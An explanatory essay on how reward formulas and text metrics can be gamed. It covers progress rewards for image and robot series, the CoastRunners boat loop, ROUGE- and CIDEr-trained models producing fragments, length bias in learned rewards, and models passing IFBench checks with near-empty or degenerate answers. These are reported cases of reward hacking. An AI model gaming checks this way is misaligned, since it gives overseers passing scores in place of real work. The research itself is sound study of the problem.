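Suppose a generator produces five portraits and a classifier estimates the age of each face. Four simple formulas for the series are:

- step share, the fraction of adjacent steps at which the estimate rises
- total gains, the sum of all the rises, ignoring the falls
- net change, the last estimate minus the first
- summed progress, all the estimates added together

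| Estimated ages | Step share | Total gains | Net change | Summed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| 20, 31, 29, 45, 60 | 0.75 | 42 | 40 | 185 |
| 40.0, 40.1, 40.2, 40.3, 40.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 201 |
| 20, 60, 20, 60, 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 0 | 180 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 60 | 0.25 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Most people would accept the series 20, 31, 29, 45, 60, which covers forty years with one small dip. Step share ranks it below five nearly identical pictures of a forty-year-old, because a rise of 0.1 years counts as much as a rise of 11. A preference oracle with a deterministic rule would label the nearly identical pictures as better every time. Requiring each rise to be at least five years would fix this, since those pictures would then score 0 and the first series would still score 0.75.

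Total gains adds up every rise and ignores every fall, so a face that jumps between 20 and 60 scores twice as high as one that ages steadily. Measurement error also raises the score. Suppose the generator repeatedly draws the same face, with tiny differences that give the classifier's age estimates a standard deviation of three years. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each step adds about 1.7 years on average (the standard deviation divided by √π). After 24 steps, the unchanging face scores as high as a person who aged from 20 to 60.

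Net change correctly gives the jumping face 0. But it depends only on the first and last faces, so four copies of a young face followed by one old face get the full 40. Summed progress rewards being old rather than getting older, and five portraits of a sixty-year-old score highest on it in the table.

Multiplying step share by net change does better than any of the four alone. The six series then score 40, 30, 0.4, 0, 10 and 0, which is roughly how a person would rank them. Even this product says nothing about whether the portraits show the same person. Photographs of five strangers aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 get full marks, and so might a slow cross-fade from a young woman to somebody else's grandfather. Nor do any of these formulas check whether the faces look real, or whether the classifier is responding to wrinkles or to the lighting. A designer would need at least one more measurement,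 such as a face-recognition comparison of every portrait with the first. (Comparing only neighbours would let the identity drift a little at each step.)

All of these image loopholes follow from the formulas' arithmetic. The table does not record the behaviour of any trained generator, and the documented exploits come from simulated vehicles.

### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. It ended up circling its starting point, 20 to 50 metres out (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

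This happened because the formula rewarded total gains towards the goal and subtracted nothing for riding away from it. If the reward had been one point per metre gained, riding a circle with a 20-metre radius would have earned 40 points a lap, because the circle's far side is 40 metres further from a goal outside it than its near side.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The final step into the goal earns 100 points, and every other step loses 1. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each forward step before the final one. Those steps now earn 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point each time. An agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

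OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case, in which an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

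DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward that helps an agent towards the real objective. The term describes the bicycle example better than the boat game. By OpenAI's account, the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the targets were the reward the agent had to maximise, not an addition to a correct one. Fixing the shaping alone would not have given the agent a reason to finish.

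### Counting old progress again

Summed progress causes trouble of a quieter kind, and robotics researchers were still dealing with it in 2026. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, wanted to label pairs of clips from robot runs without asking people. They measured progress by comparing the robot's camera images with those of an expert demonstration:

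P(t, j) = exp(−λ × distance between robot image t and expert image j)

C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)}

P is close to 1 when the two images match, and λ sets how quickly P falls as they differ. C measures how much of the demonstration, up to image j, the robot has matched in the right order. Because of the maximum, C never decreases. The progress score at time t is C up to the second-last expert image, multiplied by P for the last one.

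Adding up the scores in each clip is the obvious way to compare two clips, but it can favour an idle robot over one that is making progress. Suppose one clip shows a robot standing idle at a score of 0.9 for ten steps, and the other shows a robot whose score rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.60. The idle clip sums to 9.0 and the other to 3.75, so the oracle ranks the idle clip higher. Luu and colleagues call this temporal double-counting, because each step receives credit again for everything the robot had achieved before the clip began.

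Their repair is to reward each step with the change in the score since the step before. When these changes are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

R = score at the end of the clip − score just before it began.

The idle clip now scores 0 and the climbing clip scores 0.5. The score is a telescoping sum, so it reduces to the net change formula applied to a stretch of a run. The researchers also discard pairs whose scores are too close together, which removes labels based on trivial differences.

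The progress score can fall, although they describe it as one that never does. Under their equations, C never falls, but the score also includes P for the last image, which can drop when the robot moves away. This matters when the reward is the change in score. If the score never fell, the reward could never be negative, and a robot that dropped the cup it had just lifted would lose no reward.

*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed version. At each step, a learned model scores progress from 0 to 1, and that score is the reward. An episode ends at success, at failure or after 500 steps, with no bonus for finishing. The researchers acknowledge that this can favour long, unfinished runs with high scores over early completion.

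The incentive to stop short of finishing can be large. Suppose progress rises by 0.01 per step, and each reward counts 1% less than the one before, as in their training. A run that finishes at step 100 collects about 27 points, while one that reaches 0.9 and stays there until the time limit collects about 59.

The method still outperformed its rivals. On 18 long tasks that the reward model had not seen in pretraining, the robots succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for robots that only imitated demonstrations and 22.6% for the best competing method. The per-step reward did not include success, so the formula could not have inflated these figures. The policies also started from imitation, which may have kept most of them away from the hovering strategy. *RoboLongR* acknowledges the loophole but does not show that a robot used it.

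As a precaution, if three runs in a row on the same task fail after reaching a score above 0.65, Chen and colleagues retrain the reward model to score all three nearer to zero. They acknowledge that this can also suppress credit for useful partial progress, because a failure at the end doesn't show where the score went wrong.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding differences has a theory behind it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when researchers can add an extra reward to a task without changing which policy is best. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

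F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Over a run of T steps, with later rewards discounted in the usual way, the extra payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The terms between the start and end of the run cancel. If the end term is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same total, so adding it doesn't change how the original reward ranks policies.

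The end term vanishes when γ is below 1 and the run never ends (provided Φ has a limit), or when the run stops in a state whose potential is zero. When γ equals 1, according to Klassen, the theorem also requires a state that every policy eventually reaches, that the agent can never leave, and where it earns nothing further. All runs then end at the same potential, which designers can set to zero.

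In Klassen's row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 points for a step forward and take 3 away for a step back. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as without a bonus. The same change would have stopped the bicycle from gaining points by riding in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

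The guarantee is only that the best policy for the original reward stays the best, so if that reward is wrong, as it was for the boat, the agent still learns the wrong thing. Learning may also be no faster. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled the best total reward obtainable from there, and suggests approximating that value. In a grid where attempted moves succeed 80% of the time, the slides set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because that is roughly the total penalty for the remaining steps.

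If the potential is zero at the end, the shaping rewards cannot be used alone, because every run from the same start would earn the same total and there would be nothing to optimise. The theorem is about adding shaping rewards to a task that already has a goal.

### When a robot loses progress

For a robot, the natural potential is an estimate of how much of the task is done. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds γ × (next progress) − (current progress) to an ordinary reward for completing the task, and sets the potential to zero when an episode ends. The paper's main concern is the progress estimate. Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations labelled by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through counts as 50%. Because these labels only increase, the model may still predict a rise when a cup slips out of the gripper, which would reward the robot for dropping it.

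Progress is clearly lower after the cup has fallen than just before the drop, even though nobody can say exactly how much remains. Nie and colleagues train on comparisons of this kind. They marked moments when progress stalled, went backwards or recovered, using about 100,000 recorded robot runs. Training penalises the model unless it scores the dropped cup lower, by some margin, than both the moment before the drop and the moment after the recovery. Elapsed time in clean demonstrations still sets the overall scale.

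After 30 minutes of training on real robots, the method reached 60.0% success on three precise insertion tasks and 90.0% on three tasks of moving objects. The best competing learned reward reached 37.8% and 81.7%, and the completion reward alone reached 23.3% and 66.7%. All methods had the same training time, so the results reflect how quickly a robot learns. In theory, the benefit should appear in learning speed, because a bad potential can mislead an agent for a long time without changing which policy is best.

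The last step of an episode also needs care. *Event2Reward* sets the final potential to zero, so a robot that fails at a potential of 0.9 loses that 0.9 on the last step. *AtomicRL* (2026) builds its potential from the number of the current subtask and the progress within it, and sets the shaping reward itself to zero on the last step, even when the robot runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, a run that starts at 0 and times out after reaching 0.9 therefore keeps 0.9 points of shaping reward. This departs slightly from the theorem and favours failures that got further. *AtomicRL* gradually reduces the weight of the shaping term during training, which should limit the effect.

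Sometimes a setback should erase only part of a robot's progress. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, give the example of assembling a model aeroplane in nine subtasks. With six finished and the seventh half done, progress is 6.5/9. If the robot drops the screw it is inserting, progress returns to 6/9, and the robot keeps the credit for the wing it has already attached. The formula counts earlier subtasks as still finished, which would be wrong if the falling screw knocked the wing off.

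Cao and colleagues reward γʲ × (change in progress) at step j. This is almost the same as potential-based shaping, which also multiplies the new progress value by γ before subtracting the old one. With γ at 0.99, going from 0 to 0.5 and straight back earns 0.005 under their formula instead of 0. This doesn't create the bicycle's loophole, because going back and forth forever earns about 0.25 in total, while rising to 0.5 and staying there earns 0.5.

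No formula can help if the model misjudges the scene, and a single picture may not contain enough information. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that progress depends on what happened earlier. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot has to open a drawer, put something in and close it again. Closing the empty drawer produces an image that looks like success. To fix this, they give the model a memory and train it on demonstrations with the stages shuffled, where the correct score drops to zero as soon as a stage comes out of order. This can punish a robot for using a different order that would also have worked.

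### Rewarding partial progress on purpose

*Tev* (2026), a paper on AI agents doing long tasks, deliberately gives up the theorem's guarantee. When every attempt at a hard task fails, classical shaping gives them all the same total, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. *Tev* rewards the change in a potential and does not subtract the accumulated reward at the end, so a near miss scores higher than an early failure. The potential falls when the agent destroys finished work and reaches 1 only if the attempt passes the task's final check. Every passing attempt outscores every failing one. The drawback is that, among failures, the agent may learn to collect whatever partial credit is easiest to reach.

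Differences in score can also show which part of an output deserves the credit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write drawing code that reproduces a picture. They drew the unfinished image after every command and rewarded the change in its similarity to the target. These changes show which commands helped, but they contain no new information about the finished picture, because they add up to its similarity to the target minus that of a blank canvas.

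Kaduri and colleagues point out that every change to a drawing can be positive even if the drawing stops far short of the target, which is another form of the problem with the motionless portrait series. They therefore combined the reward for changes with a reward for the final image. On a benchmark of illustrations, a held-out measure of similarity to the target rose from 85.5 out of 100 for the original model to 92.9 with the final reward alone, 95.9 with the reward for changes alone and 97.5 with both. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the combined version to the one trained on the final reward alone 74% of the time.

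### Checking an image series for resets and stagnation

The closest thing to a full check on a series of pictures comes from a dataset rather than a training reward. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studies how far an object can change before people and models stop using its name. The study needed series of up to 20 images in which one feature, such as the object's shape, differed more and more from the original.

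For most of the generated changes, an image generator edited its own previous output at each level. A judge, Gemini-2.5 Flash, compared each new image with the one before it and checked whether the edit was clearly visible and whether anything else had changed. If the image failed, the judge wrote a more specific instruction and the generator tried again, up to ten times. For changes that can run out, such as removing parts, the judge could also end the series when nothing was left to remove.

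The same model judged the whole series after every five levels and again at the end. It rejected any image that looked more like the original than the previous image did, which Tür and colleagues call a reset. It also rejected runs of three or more images that looked the same. The generator replaced the rejected images, and the check ran again for up to three rounds. Finally, the model rated how intact the object was in each image from 0 to 100, so that the researchers could remove near-duplicates and fill the largest gaps.

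The jumping face would fail this protocol at its first return to 20, and the motionless series would fail for stagnation. Asking whether anything else had changed covers what all four formulas miss. Tür and colleagues expected their objects to become unrecognisable, so a portrait project would need to ask specifically about the person's identity.

Even so, when the researchers checked 100 pairs of neighbouring images, they found 18 unsatisfactory. If faults occurred independently at that rate, about one series in seven would complete ten steps without one. In some of the 18 pairs, the generator had not made the requested change properly. In others, it had made the change but also altered something else, for example by removing one part of the object and adding a new one elsewhere. A formula that measured only whether the requested part had gone would give such an image the maximum score.

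## Length terms, length ratios and word-overlap scores

Length is easy to measure, and engineers often put it in a scoring formula to keep summaries and answers short. But a word count carries no information about content, so the formula also needs a measure of quality. For many years, that measure was often the number of words an output shared with a reference text.

### What simple length formulas reward

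Suppose a model has to summarise a 500-word news report about an earthquake. Its engineers have a 50-word reference summary and a list of five keywords. The model writes a sensible 45-word summary that contains each keyword once.

| Formula | Sensible summary | Output with the top score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − output length / source length | 0.91 | Nothing at all |
| 1 − (gap between output and reference length) / reference length | 0.90 | Any 50 words, such as "the" fifty times |
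| Keywords / words | 0.11 | The single word "earthquake" |

Averaging the three scores doesn't help. The sensible summary gets 0.64 and the single word "earthquake" gets 0.67. If the program counts every occurrence of a keyword, "earthquake" written fifty times gets 0.97. (The example is invented, and these are loopholes in the arithmetic, not exploits.)

### Length guards in BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

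Older text metrics include guards against such outputs. BLEU, a score for machine translation, starts from precision, the share of the output's words and short phrases that also occur in a reference translation. *CIDEr* (2014), which introduced a score for image captions, explains that BLEU clips its counts, so a word earns credit no more often than it occurs in any one reference. An output that repeats "earthquake" fifty times would then earn credit for only one or two of them.

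Precision also favours very short outputs, because a single correct word has a precision of 1. When the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty:

BP = exp(1 − reference length / output length)

With a 10-word reference, a five-word output gets a brevity penalty of exp(−1), or about 0.37, and a one-word output gets exp(−9), or about 0.0001. Overlong outputs need no such penalty, because words that are not in the reference already lower the precision.

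ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, depends mainly on recall, the share of the reference's words that the output contains, so copying the whole article would give excellent recall. Researchers therefore combine recall with precision, or cut each summary to the length of the reference before scoring it.

The original CIDEr score could rise when a caption repeated certain words over a long sentence. CIDEr-D, a more robust version, makes three changes. It stops treating "dog" and "dogs" as the same word, so captions have to use the right grammatical form to match. It multiplies the score by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between caption and reference, so a gap of six words leaves 61% of the score. It also clips the counts of repeated phrases, because a model could otherwise get around the length penalty by repeating phrases until the caption was long enough.

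The length penalty suited short captions better than long ones, because it penalises a six-word gap equally whether the reference has 10 words or 60. *CIDEr-R* (2021) replaced the constant 72 in the penalty with the square of the reference length, so the same gap leaves 70% of the score for a 10-word reference and 99% for a 60-word one. It also added a separate penalty for repetition.

### Summarisers and captioners trained on overlap

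Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser in three ways. One version learned to predict the next word of human-written summaries. Another was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference. The third combined both objectives. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

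| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Human raters found the version with the highest ROUGE scores by far the worst to read, which makes it a case of reward hacking by a trained model. Its summaries often broke into fragments towards the end. One summary of a motor-racing report finished with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the word-prediction model's summary of the same report. A reward based on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length.

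Paulus and colleagues kept ROUGE unchanged and solved the readability problem by combining it with a word-prediction objective, which kept the summaries close to what people write, much as the drift penalty does for image generators. The combined version beat word prediction alone on both human ratings, though only by about 0.3 points, so ROUGE may have been somewhat useful as a reward once the other objective kept the sentences readable.

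In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), training on a ROUGE reward again gave higher ROUGE scores, but in a test with only 20 articles and three raters, people preferred summaries from a model trained on a learned reward. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept ROUGE and added rewards for covering the important points and for making claims that follow from the article. People preferred its summaries to those of an earlier system, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rewards from that of ROUGE. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) adds that ROUGE's faults probably grow when researchers use it as both the reward and the test.

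CIDEr-D was exploited too, although it was designed to resist gaming. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), incomplete captions ending in fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the early gains. Clipping doesn't prevent this if the reference also contains "with a". The length penalty can even encourage it, because an eight-word caption keeps only 95% of its score against a ten-word reference, and adding "with a" brings that to 100%. Counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word fixed the problem completely, because hardly any reference contains "with a" followed by that marker.

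The human ratings for captions are more favourable than those for summaries. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), raters judged captions for 492 images and found 38% of those from a word-prediction model at least "okay", compared with 87% of those written by people. All the models trained on metric scores did significantly better than the word-prediction model. The best was trained on SPIDEr, an equal mix of CIDEr and SPICE. It beat a model trained on a mix of BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and a fourth metric by 4 points, even though it scored lower on all four metrics. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in two descriptions, was a poor reward on its own because it largely ignores syntax, and it led to captions such as "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street".

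### BLEU again, with stronger models

By 2025 most researchers had given up on word overlap as a reward for open-ended writing. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried it again, using GRPO to train a modern language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the BLEU score against a reference answer as the reward. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the same model trained with a learned reward model. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the two trained models without knowing which model had written which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second researcher preferred the answer from the model trained with the learned reward in the remaining 47.5%. The two methods look roughly equal, but the test is too small to confirm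 this.

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier attempts to better starting models, references and algorithms. The starting model seems especially important, because a model that already writes whole sentences rarely produces the fragments that a BLEU reward could reinforce. They also trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts, which gave the model little time to learn to exploit the reward.

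The length of the reference still matters. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the references, they were about 1.6 times as long as the answers being compared, and BLEU agreed with people's choices more than 72% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement fell to 69.5%. One explanation is the brevity penalty, which multiplies the score of an answer shorter than the reference by a number below 1. Against a 450-word reference, lengthening an answer from 100 to 110 words raises this multiplier by 50%, from 0.030 to 0.045, so BLEU becomes largely a measure of length.

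### When longer answers win

Chang and colleagues also tested a rule that always prefers the longer of two answers. It matched people's preferences 65.1% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. A reward model trained on those preferences can easily learn the same rule.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this affected training. They trained language models on learned rewards for answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They grouped the outputs by length in bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also trained models on length alone, using the closeness formula from the earthquake example with a target length chosen for each dataset. Simulated judges compared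 each trained model with the one it started from.

| Data | Average tokens before and after | Reward gain left at equal length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. Only 2% of the gain remained when answers were compared with earlier ones of similar length, but this figure needs some care because training had lengthened the answers so much that few could be matched. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the gain was smaller. Of that gain, 15.1% remained after matching, so most of the improvement still came from length.

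The length-only results are surprising because any filler of the right length would have earned the maximum reward. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the models away from filler and led them to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but hardly changed on Stack. The judges may also have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than length-only training did, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

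A model's win rate means little without the lengths of the answers compared. Researchers can check whether the winning model's advantage remains among answers of equal length, and report how often the longer answer wins. On Chang and colleagues' data, an automatic judge that agreed with people 70% of the time would beat always choosing the longer answer by only five percentage points.

Subtracting points for length did not reliably correct length bias. Singhal and colleagues found that training with such a penalty failed on two of the three datasets. On the third it shortened the answers, but the simulated judges preferred the unpenalised model. Balancing the preference data, so that longer answers did not win more often, worked very well on Stack but less well elsewhere. On Stack, the answers became shorter than the original model's and won 57% of comparisons against answers from ordinary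 training. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model alongside the main reward model to absorb the length bias, then discarded the small model before training the policy.

### Penalties on long reasoning

In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on length has concerned reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Shorter working saves computing time. A common formula, as given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), is

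reward = 1 − γ × tokens if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

The constant γ has to be small, because a correct answer scores below a wrong one once γ × tokens exceeds 1. According to the paper, simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes models less accurate, even when γ is small.

A small experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows how a formula can reward that loss. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token whether the answer was right or wrong. After 50 steps, its average answer to GSM8K's school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. At those averages, the reward rises from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, although the model lost a third of its correct answers. On a harder set of problems, the model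 began with 15.3% accuracy and 97.3 tokens per answer, which gives an expected reward of −0.33, less than the 0 it would have received for writing nothing.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 reward formulas on one model, Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives results on 500 mathematics problems after 1,000 to 1,200 training steps. In the formulas, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the length of the reasoning as a fraction of the maximum.

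| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| c | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| c − 0.3ℓ | 68.0% | 561 |
| c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ), first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ), second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| c plus an adaptive bonus | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Rewarding correctness alone cut the length by 26% without lowering accuracy. The uniform penalty in the third row gave 86.8% accuracy and 3,279 tokens after 400 steps, but performance later collapsed. The final model solved none of the 30 problems from a harder competition, compared with 30% for the original model.

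Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and after the division a length penalty with a weight of 0.01 favours shorter answers as strongly as one with a weight of 0.3. No advantage can exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16, so the advantages cannot diverge to infinity, as the paper claims they do. But even moderate pressure towards shorter answers can do harm if it recurs throughout training.

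From this they conclude that a length term should apply only to correct answers, but their results do not strongly support that rule. One of the two runs that followed it collapsed, possibly because an easy question produces groups in which every answer is right and length is again the only difference. Another published formula, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and the model trained on it fell to 55.8%. The three formulas they used to test small penalties on wrong answers, as printed, take fewer points from a long wrong answer than from a short one, which is the opposite of what the analysis assumes. The models trained on these formulas still collapsed to short answers.

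The adaptive bonus also applies only to correct answers, but its weight changes during training. The weight starts at 0.02, grows in steps of 2% while accuracy holds steady, and shrinks in steps of 5% if accuracy falls by more than two points. The formula also measures length against a recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. This design is sensible because it relaxes the pressure when shorter answers start to bring more mistakes. The evidence comes from one small model and apparently one run, which is thin given that two runs of a simpler formula ended so differently. On the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, accuracy still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

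*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods of length control across three models and found that the accuracy of a single answer peaked at a middle length, so shortening the reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. With longer reasoning, the model's most common answer was more often right, but its individual answers varied more. The best penalty strength differed between methods and models, so a strength that worked in one project may be wrong for the next.

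### Where a length term helped

Models can also shorten or lengthen their answers when the formula has no length term. Training with constraint checkers can produce very short answers, and training with checklists can produce very long ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about sound recordings stopped reasoning almost entirely, and its responses shrank towards zero length. Adding a reward for good reasoning steps, with no length penalty, made the responses grow without limit. With both the reward and the penalty, length stayed stable. The penalty worked here because it counteracted a reward that favoured longer text.

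LinkedIn had a more practical reason to shorten text. It uses a small language model to rank jobs for each search, and the job descriptions took up about 94% of what that model had to read. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes how its engineers trained a second model to summarise the descriptions, with the reward

−(change in the ranker's output) − w × (summary length / original length)².

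The first term compares the ranker's yes-or-no probabilities for the summary with those for the full description. With w at 0.4, the descriptions became 93% shorter and ranking quality fell by 2%, the most the engineers would accept. Leaving the descriptions out lowered ranking quality by 9%. Without this training, the model's summaries lowered it by 2.5% and removed only about half the text.

An empty summary would avoid the length penalty, but the first term would lower its score wherever the description affected the ranking. That term also varies continuously, so summaries in a group will usually differ in quality as well as length, unlike a group of answers that are all correct. Squaring the ratio also reduces the incentive to shorten summaries that are already short. At w = 0.4, cutting a description in half reduces the penalty by 0.30 points, while going from 10% of its length to 5%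 reduces it by only 0.003. A large enough weight overcomes this protection. In a run with w = 10, the summaries became 98% shorter and ranking quality fell by 3.9%.

As a side effect of the reward, the summaries tended to be in English even when the job description was in another language, and the ranking score didn't penalise this. It does no harm while LinkedIn uses the summaries only for ranking, but it would be a fault if job seekers saw them.

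## Programmatic checks that an empty answer can pass

A short program can check many kinds of instructions, such as to stay within a word limit, use a keyword three times, avoid commas or write everything in capitals. Researchers first used these "verifiable instructions" to test language models and then to train them.

### Requests, constraints and checks

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, with a benchmark called IFEval. They wanted an alternative to human raters and to model judges, which may be biased or mistaken. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, each with its own checking program. A prompt combines a request, such as naming the builder of the first artificial ice rink, with one or more constraints, such as using fewer than 487 words.

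Exact checks can fail a good answer. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks used for bold break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score. It checks eight versions of the answer, made by keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the answer if any version passes. They acknowledge that this lets some bad answers through. With a 50-word limit, for example, a model could write 500 words on the first line and 20 on the second, and it would pass because one version drops the first line.

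Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, added a harder benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. They also released 29 types for training, known as IFTrain. In its simplest form, the training reward is the share of checks passed:

r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer passes check i and 0 if it fails. The request does not appear in the formula. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in at most 100 words, without commas. The single word "Plants" earns the full reward of 1, while a good explanation with one comma earns 0.5.

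A blank answer fails because the IFEval scoring program from Google Research (2024) runs a check only if the answer contains text. But a single full stop counts as text and would pass both checks on photosynthesis. "Empty" below therefore means an answer with some text but almost no content.

An empty answer can pass even when the checks include a minimum length. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which a trained model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The model wrote the five keywords in bold, over and over.

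### Frontier models on IFBench

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured the constraint satisfaction and response quality of frontier models on IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts on which the answer passes every check under loose scoring. For response quality, three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated only how well the answer dealt with the request, on a scale from 1 to 10.

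Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. In a second comparison, every model scored well when it saw the request without the constraint, so the models giving worse answers were not simply weaker. With the constraint added, scores dropped most for the models that satisfied the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

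Some loss of quality is unavoidable, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The judges may also mark down an odd format that the user asked for, because they rate the answer against the request alone. Neither reason excuses DeepSeek V4 Pro, since almost any explanation has room for five numbers. An IFBench score alone would not reveal the problem, but the evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses only that score to assess instruction following.

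### Training on the checks

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in training. They compared published versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, saved after DPO with versions saved after a later stage of reinforcement learning that included constraint checks. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. The later stage also covered other tasks, so this comparison cannot show that the checks caused the worse answers.

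Their own training runs are better evidence. They used GRPO with the share-of-checks reward on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. The five settings were two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting.

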